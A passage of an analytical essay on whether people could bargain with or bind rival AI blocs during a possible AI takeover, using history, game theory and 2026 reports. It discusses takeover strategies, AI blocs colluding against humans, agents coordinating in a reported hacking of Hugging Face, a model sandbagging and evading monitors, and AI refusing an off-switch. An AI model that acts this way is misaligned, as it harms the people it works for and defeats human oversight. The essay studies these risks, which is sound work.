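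Yudkowsky and Soares are equally doubtful about human judgement. They point out that a person and a chess program together now play worse than the program alone, and that doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI alone. They add that a superintelligence that wanted a variety of opinions could design AI systems that differ from one another more than people do. But chess games and diagnoses have clear right and wrong answers. People may keep an advantage in judging what people want, though only a bloc that cared about satisfying those wants would value it.

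Companies and governments own the data centres, issue the permits and control most of the money. During the rivalry, a bloc with their support can buy chips openly and connect to the power grid. This support is worth most to the bloc while outsiders still care about it. Hungary's Communists, for example, needed the Smallholders to make their government respectable until it had a peace treaty, and the worst attacks on the Smallholders came soon afterwards. Automation leaves people with less power to withhold anything other than their consent, though it does not directly replace consent itself. A strike has little effect if machines do the work, and a government has less to fear from citizens whose taxes or military service it no longer needs.

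Megan Kinniment, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has warned that armies might one day need very few people or none, which would make it easier for a person or organisation to seize power (張, 2025, *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*, Central News Agency, Taiwan). Until then, people might do an AI bloc's fighting for it. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them. By the end, the advisers hold the real power and use the humans who obey them to put down the rest. A victorious AI bloc might also want to disarm its human allies, much as Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov after the army had helped to keep Khrushchev in power.

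A bloc can value territory even if it has no use for the people living there. An AI bloc might want land for mines or power plants no matter how much the landowners had helped it, just as New York wanted the Oneida's land despite their help.

Two blocs that distrust each other might want a third party to inspect data centres, hold disputed equipment or witness an agreement. People may be weak enough for both blocs to accept them in that role, but a more intelligent bloc might easily deceive them. Acting as this third party is the one contribution that could become more valuable when the rivalry cools, because a treaty needs monitoring. It would lose that value if AI systems could check each other's conduct more reliably than people. People would also depend on the blocs to respect their decisions. Even Russia, a great power, failed to arbitrate between Bulgaria and its allies in 1913.

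Finally, an AI bloc might want people to live well even if they contributed nothing. Neither victory nor automation would remove that motive, so the outcome would depend on whether that bloc had a say in the settlement. Suppose there were two equal blocs, and keeping everyone alive and comfortable took 1 per cent of their combined resources. If only one bloc cared about people, it could sign a treaty with the other and provide all of that from 2 per cent of its own share. If the indifferent bloc won outright, people would get nothing. People with one sympathetic patron should therefore prefer a treaty to that patron's defeat, although they might do even better if the patron won.

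Yudkowsky and Soares think that this kind of concern for people is unlikely to arise. They argue that an AI builds a flourishing human civilisation in only a small fraction of possible outcomes. But counting outcomes does not show how likely each one is, because developers are trying to make systems that care about people. Nobody yet knows whether they will succeed.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

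Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in September 2026 on how much of their own research AI systems do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. On more than 90 per cent of the work, AI either led or did large parts of the task under close human direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

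The change had been fast. Claude led less than 1 per cent of work in February, according to Mint, and 1 per cent in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Only a tiny part of its agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities. But by mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 working days of labour for every day of human labour.

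Both companies were measuring themselves. Anthropic based its ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, and OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether its agents had succeeded. In May, METR (2026) had already argued that a staff survey Anthropic used to assess the risks of automated research provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions.

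METR later spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. It reported in November that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers still controlled the process and used AI mainly as an assistant. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself.

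This was a more independent check, but outsiders cannot fully verify it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful; Anthropic said it could help other developers move faster. METR also warned that the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away, but accepts that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

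Human researchers may become more valuable before they become unnecessary. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work ten times faster. The project now takes 19 days, and more than half of that is the 10 days of work that only people can do. Similarly, human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People who do the last indispensable part of a job have leverage because they can hold up the rest. If AI then learns to do that part too, they lose their leverage almost at once, with little time to turn it into anything lasting.

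This leverage would not belong to humanity as a whole, either. A few thousand researchers might be able to bargain with an AI bloc while everyone else had nothing to offer it. Even within the companies, people see few of the cases that automated monitoring flags. According to Mint, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week for further automated checks and passes about 50 of them to people.

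All these figures are about research and software. They do not show whether machines can maintain a power station or run a chip factory, so people could lose their leverage in research well before they lose it in physical work. But automated researchers would presumably work on better robots, which could make that gap short.

### Would the blocs settle with each other first?

Even people who were still useful would lose much of their bargaining power if rival AI blocs found it easier to deal with each other than with humans. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that the blocs would find it easier, however hostile they were to each other. Its main argument is that powerful parties talk to each other more often than to weak ones, and can revise their terms at each meeting without the weak party there to object. The essay also considers the possibility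 that AI systems could read one another's code.

Its example is a tribe that meets two rival colonial powers and offers to help one of them cheat the other. The offer is good, but while the chosen power considers it, its diplomats keep meeting the other power and hint at the tribe's hostility to win small concessions. The other power guesses the tribe's plan and makes the chosen power a better offer, and the two exploit the tribe together.

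Past peace conferences give this argument some support. Orlando's colleagues agreed to the Greek landing at Smyrna while he was away from Paris, and Churchill and Roosevelt accepted Stalin's claim to eastern Poland at Tehran without telling the Polish government. However, a seat at Tehran would probably not have saved eastern Poland, because the Soviet army was about to enter it. People might also narrow the communication gap by letting AI systems negotiate for them, if they could trust those systems.

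How much people would have to offer an AI system to side with them depends on what it could expect to gain by escaping human control with its rival. Suppose two equally strong systems could escape together and then fight each other for a prize worth 100. If they were sure to escape, each would expect to win 50 on average, so people would have to promise one of them more than half the prize. If they had only a 40 per cent chance of escaping, and would get nothing if they failed, each would expect only 20. A promise of anything more than 20 would then be enough, provided the AI believed it.

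The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed making such conspiracies likely to fail by using many AI systems with different training and roles, including some that check the others' work. A conspiracy would then need nearly all of them to stay silent, and any one could expose it. This seems more practical inside one company or country than between rival blocs, where there may be nobody to assign the roles.

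AI systems may also get better at coordinating only gradually. People would then see groups of them begin to act together, and could respond, while those groups could still do only limited harm. But the response might be slow if each bloc's human supporters feared falling behind the other bloc.

METR's *Featured Research* lists an investigation, dated 26 August 2026, of how OpenAI's agents reasoned and collaborated during the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages. The incident suggests that separate copies of an AI system may work together. It is much weaker evidence that rival blocs would, because these agents came from one developer and had little reason to compete. Rival blocs would have different goals and good reasons to deceive each other.

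If the blocs could not make binding promises, the weaker one might have reason to protect people. In the earlier example, two large allies have strengths of 28 and 27, and a small one has 5. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the second-strongest ally needs the smallest as protection against the strongest. But if automation cut the smallest ally's strength from 5 to half a unit, the strongest would outweigh the other two combined and could remove both. The weaker bloc would want to prevent this, but building more machines might take fewer resources than strengthening its human allies.

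In a reply to the "Common-Sense Case", one reader predicts that AI systems which partly share human values will form a coalition around humanity, and that the others will unite against it. The reader compares this to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. The comparison offers humans limited comfort, because the Allies needed Stalin, and Poland, though one of the Allies, lost its independence when they won.

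The economist Robin Hanson argues that AI systems will need laws to live peacefully with one another, and that they would hesitate to seize human property because doing so would weaken a legal order they all relied on. The case of the Oneida suggests that this protection has limits. New York took their land in breach of federal law without making its own citizens' property any less secure, because everyone could see whom the exception applied to. AI systems might distinguish human owners from AI owners just as easily.

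European governments did something similar on a larger scale at a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, where they agreed on rules for claiming African territory with no Africans present. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to be able to conquer the world in much the same way, even while they compete fiercely with one another. But colonial rivalry sometimes protected a weaker state. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and in 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep their troops out of its central region. Siam lost outlying territory to both but stayed independent. Britain and France wanted a buffer between their empires, but AI blocs might have no use for one.

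### The conquistadors and their allies

Rivalry could also push an AI bloc to act before it was strong enough to manage without people. Suppose a bloc would have a 40 per cent chance of seizing the world's data centres if it tried now. If it waited until it was stronger, it would have a 90 per cent chance, but only if its rival had not struck first. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival strikes first, waiting gives the bloc a 45 per cent chance overall. If human allies could raise its chance of succeeding now to 60 per cent, it would strike at once.

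In this example, human help is worth a great deal to the bloc. It also causes the attack, so the people who gave it would have helped start a war against everyone else.

Cortés was under similar pressure in Mexico. He was acting without permission, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his own to arrest him. He made up for his small numbers with local allies, who formed 98 per cent of his army according to Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. Kokotajlo sees conquest as largely a diplomatic process, in which each victory brings in more allies for the next battle. An AI that started with few resources might grow the same way, without any overwhelming new weapon.

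Cortés still needed those allies after the Aztecs fell. Kokotajlo points out that Cortés immediately sent native armies against neighbouring states. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, another participant noted that the Spanish left most local rulers in place for years. The Spanish did not speak the local languages at first, and they relied on existing systems of tribute and labour.

Quarrels among the Spaniards did little to help the people they conquered. In Peru, the conquistadors fought a civil war while they were still putting down Inca rebellions, yet they kept control of the country.

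The comparison is weakest on numbers. The Spaniards needed local soldiers, officials and farmers for generations because so few Spaniards had come. An AI bloc could copy its best systems as fast as it could obtain chips, and with capable robots it could add workers and soldiers the same way. So even if human allies mattered a great deal in its first campaign, they might matter very little by the second.

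## Whether AI systems could bind themselves to human partners

People whose help mattered less after each campaign would need a promise that still held once they were no longer useful. Kings and governments could seldom give one, because allies could not check in advance what they would do after winning. Software may be different, because another party can read a program before it runs, and the program will then do what its code specifies.

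### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) applied this idea to the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Two selfish players who play only once will both defect and get 1 each.

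Now suppose that each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by being the only one to switch programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

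Comparing programs' texts is fragile, since an extra space in one program is enough to make both defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, therefore study programs that run each other, so that two programs that act alike count as the same. Another kind of program cooperates only if it can prove, within a set length, that the other will. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) that two of these programs cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough, even though each needs a proof about the other.

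People can't submit themselves as readable programs, but they may not have to. In the earlier example of a broken promise, the junior partner helps first and the victor is supposed to pay it 25 units later. If people could read an AI bloc's program and see that it pays anyone who has helped, they could rely on the payment, and the program would only need to observe whether they had helped.

However, Tennenholtz assumes that a computer runs the programs exactly as submitted, so no player can swap its program after the other has read it. A winning AI bloc would probably control the computers, so it could show people one program and run another.

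### Merging goals

Two AI systems could also merge into one. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, suggests in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that they could do this by combining their utility functions, which are numerical rankings of the outcomes they want. If one wanted to build telescopes and the other to prove theorems, the merged system would do some of each, in agreed proportions, and neither would have to trust the other afterwards.

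Dai thinks this undermines Robin Hanson's argument that shared laws would protect human property, because merged systems would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai also argues that an AI that lets people switch it off or change it could not merge with one that does not. A bloc that gave people such control might therefore be unable to merge with its rivals, and might fall behind blocs that could merge.

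One objection is that today's AI systems are trained networks, which may contain no explicit list of goals to combine. Having a copy of the network doesn't solve this, just as a brain scan doesn't reveal whether someone will keep a promise. Dai answers that AI systems could negotiate and then jointly build a successor whose goals are a compromise. But each side would have to check that the other had not tampered with the successor's training. Each side would also have to hand over its resources to the successor, and whichever did so first would take a risk.

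AI systems might cooperate without merging or reading each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues cite the agents that attacked Hugging Face, some of which ended their own runs to get information for others. In their own experiments, programs played the prisoner's dilemma with partial information about their opponents, and cooperated more when they had more information. The result may not carry over to trained networks, because these were formal programs. Duclaux and colleagues still take it as a warning that AI systems meant to check one another could collude.

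### If only the blocs can bind each other

As an invented example, suppose two AI blocs have strengths of 26 and 20, and their human partners have a strength of 8. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, where nobody can make a binding promise, all three stay in the coalition because the smaller bloc needs the humans as protection against the larger one.

If the blocs can bind each other, the smaller one no longer needs this protection. The blocs drop the humans, and both gain.

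| Who can make binding promises | Larger bloc's share | Smaller bloc's share | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| Only the two blocs, to each other | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| All three, to anyone | 0% | 71% | 29% |

The humans do best when everyone can make binding promises. The smaller bloc then prefers them to its larger rival, because it gets a bigger share of what they win together. But the humans and the smaller bloc would have only 28 units against the larger bloc's 26, and the larger bloc could try to buy off either partner by offering more than a proportional share. So people can't count on the outcome in the last row, although it suggests that they have more to fear from being left out of binding agreements than from such agreements in general.

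The figures are also based on the assumption that removing the humans would destroy none of what is at stake. If it would destroy 15 per cent or more, neither bloc would gain from removing them, even if the agreement between the blocs were perfectly reliable.

### What a promise to people would need

People would have to be able to check an AI bloc's promise before they helped it. The promise would also have to hold after the AI systems were retrained or copied. Even after winning, the bloc would have to be unable to break the promise or stand to lose a lot by breaking it.

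Even if an AI means to keep its promise to human partners, its bloc may retrain or replace it within months, and the successor may have different goals. A company still owes its debts when its managers change, because a court can make it pay. An AI bloc would need a similar way to enforce its promises after a change of model, such as chips that ran only approved versions. People would then have to keep the bloc from making chips without that restriction.

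Copying makes checking harder, because inspectors might approve one copy of a system while the bloc ran an altered copy elsewhere. They would need to understand the copy in front of them and also know what was running in every large data centre.

Human promises failed to meet the last condition more often than any other. An AI bloc could also fail to meet it in a new way, by making a sincere promise and then changing its own goals once the promise became a burden.

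### How well people can inspect AI systems

Developers have complete copies of their models but cannot read a model's intentions from them the way Tennenholtz's players read a program. One method they use instead is to monitor a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. This became harder in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating.

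In tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it rated Astra as better aligned overall. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

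The fall in flags is encouraging but hard to interpret. The model may be behaving better, or it may just be writing down less of its incriminating reasoning. OpenAI itself concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

AI systems may become even harder to inspect. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, a design that passes information repeatedly through the same network layers. They feared that other companies would copy the design and extend it until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it made Astra itself harder to monitor. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

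Even if a model passed every current test, people would not have good evidence of how it would behave after a victory. Inspectors cannot stage a convincing world takeover, and a system that can hide its abilities in a test might also hide its plans. On the evidence available in 2026, human partners could not verify that an AI bloc would keep its promises to them.

AI systems may be no better than people at inspecting one another, since they would face the same unreadable networks. But if they learned to read them before people did, the blocs could make binding commitments to each other while people still had to take their promises on trust.

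### Rights, contracts and trade

If people cannot verify what an AI intends, they might still give it reasons to keep the peace. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes doing this by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. Under present law, the company that owns an AI can switch it off or retrain it if the company doesn't want the AI to have the goals it has. The AI therefore has reason to resist, and people have reason to act before it can. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a prisoner's dilemma in which each side tries to disempower the other, although both would be better off at peace.

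They do not think a contract could enforce an AI's promise not to destroy humanity, because if the AI broke it, nobody would be left to sue. They rely instead on a very large number of small trades. For example, people might supply computing power and receive a cure for a cancer in return. Each trade would leave both sides slightly better off, and a war would end all future trades.

Their argument works best when neither side can win easily. In one example, a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 per cent of the resources from fighting, so both prefer an equal split, even before counting gains from trade.

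Suppose instead that a bloc has already won its rivalry and holds 85 units, while people hold 15. If it could take everything and lose only 2 units in the fighting, it would end up with 98, a gain of 13. It would therefore keep the peace only if trade with people were worth more than 13 units to it.

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade between people and AI systems could stay valuable even if the systems were better at every task. Suppose an AI can spend an hour either on research worth 100 or on maintenance that would take a person two hours. If the AI has no time to spare, it gains by paying the person up to 50 an hour to do the maintenance while it does the research. But if it can run another copy of itself for 3 an hour, it will pay the person no more than 1.50 an hour. If the person needs 2 an hour to live on, the trade stops. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal does little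 good once AI systems no longer gain from hiring people.

They also suggest ways to keep the victor's losses from war high. One is a "dead-hand" system that people could trigger in an emergency to cripple the production of advanced AI chips. This would hurt AI systems more than people, who do most of their computing on simpler hardware. If it raised the victor's losses from 2 units to 20, fighting would leave the bloc with 80, less than the 85 it already had, so the bloc would keep the peace even without gains from trade. This is the old practice of holding a hostage, and it has the same weakness, because the bloc would try to disable the system before breaking its promise.

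The proposed rights come with duties. AI systems might have to disclose how they used their computing power, and the law might forbid them to improve themselves without human oversight. Salib and Goldstein would not give them a right to reproduce, partly because many copies might coordinate easily enough to remove the incentive for peace. The same problem would arise if two rival blocs could make binding agreements with each other.

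Property rights would at least give an AI something for a court to take away. But a court needs police or soldiers to enforce its judgments, and a victorious bloc might control both. The proposal is therefore more promising as a way to keep AI systems from becoming that strong than as protection once they have.

### Limiting how fast the balance shifts

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that growing AI power creates the commitment problem that Fearon described between states. The AI can foresee that people may want to attack before it grows stronger, so it may attack first.

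Some possible concessions would make the problem worse. If people let an AI improve itself a little, it gains a little more power to demand changes later. If the AI lets people install an off-switch, it gives up power to them. An off-switch would be one of the strongest guarantees an AI could offer, but the AI might refuse it for that reason.

Goldstein suggests capping how fast AI capabilities grow and measuring them better, so that each side knows how strong the other is. A cap could give people time to secure their reward while they were still needed, but rival blocs would accept one only if they could check that the others were obeying it. Goldstein is writing about AI systems of roughly human-level power, and he says that bargaining models no longer apply when one side is so much stronger that it would lose almost nothing in a war.

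Like Drexler, he recommends making AI systems differ from one another so that it is harder for them to act together. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man with six bullets holds off a mob of twenty because its members cannot coordinate. Human partners with 8 of 54 units of strength would be in a similar position, and might be safe as long as the two blocs could not trust each other.

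### Deals with AI systems that hide their goals

Most work on deals between people and AI systems is about promises people would make to an AI. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny and colleagues, 2025) considers AI systems that secretly work against their developers but have less than a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. People would offer such a system a donation to a foundation that served its interests. In return, it might admit that its goals differed from theirs, or help to make later systems safe.

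The AI is the junior partner in a deal with humans. It expects more capable successors to replace it, and those successors may not share its goals, so it has few better options. But it has to trust people to pay after it stops being useful. Stastny and colleagues expect most of the money to stay in escrow until the world is stable enough for people to judge whether the AI cooperated.

Suppose an early system has a 1 per cent chance of seizing a prize worth 100, so rebellion is worth 1 to it. If people offer it 3 and it thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that they will keep their promise, the offer is worth 1.5 and it should accept. A system with a 40 per cent chance of success and the same doubt about the promise would need an offer of more than 80. Stastny and colleagues also doubt that very powerful systems with large ambitions would accept.

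Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the proposal, thinks more of its value may come from learning that an AI is misaligned. If a system that everyone trusted accepted a deal and revealed its real goals, people might become much more careful. But an AI might find it hard to prove that it was misaligned, and people could use what it revealed against it, so it would need some assurance before agreeing to negotiate.

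Escrow would work less well for a promise from an AI bloc to people than for a promise from people to an early AI. An early AI can hope that human courts and banks will still exist when it is due to be paid. People waiting for a victorious bloc to pay would need a third party that the bloc could not overrule, and there might be no such party after the bloc won.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors deals that both sides can complete and check soon over deals that depend on long-term human promises. The same advice would suit people allied with an AI bloc. They could insist on compensation as the work went on, preferably in forms the bloc could not take back. Medical knowledge would qualify, as would tools for inspecting AI systems, provided people could make sure the tools worked. Compensation in advance would not protect their lives or land after the bloc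 had won, but it might leave them better able to protect themselves.

### Guarantees from several blocs

A bloc that cannot make a believable promise alone might make one jointly with its rival. Suppose the blocs of 26 and 20 units both run a program that leaves the humans their share and sides with them against the other bloc if that bloc's program differs. If the larger bloc cheated alone, it would have 26 units against 28, and if the smaller one did, it would have 20 against 34.

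Tennenholtz proved a general version of this result for any number of players. Programs can support any possible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself even if all the others worked against it. But his proof covers only one player cheating at a time. If both blocs changed their programs together, they would have 46 units against the humans' 8, and nobody would be left to punish them.

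Adding blocs would help only if those that kept their word and the humans were together strong enough to stop the rest. The guarantees would also have to be independent of one another, unlike the British and American promises to France in 1919.

The blocs would have to inspect each other's programs to know the guarantee was in force, and the same access would let them verify a secret agreement to drop the humans. People would be safer if their own inspectors could read both systems but neither bloc could read the other. Duclaux and colleagues recommend something similar, arguing that safety may depend on controlling what AI systems know about one another. But the inspectors would then have to vouch for each bloc to the other, and blocs that wanted an agreement could still exchange their programs.
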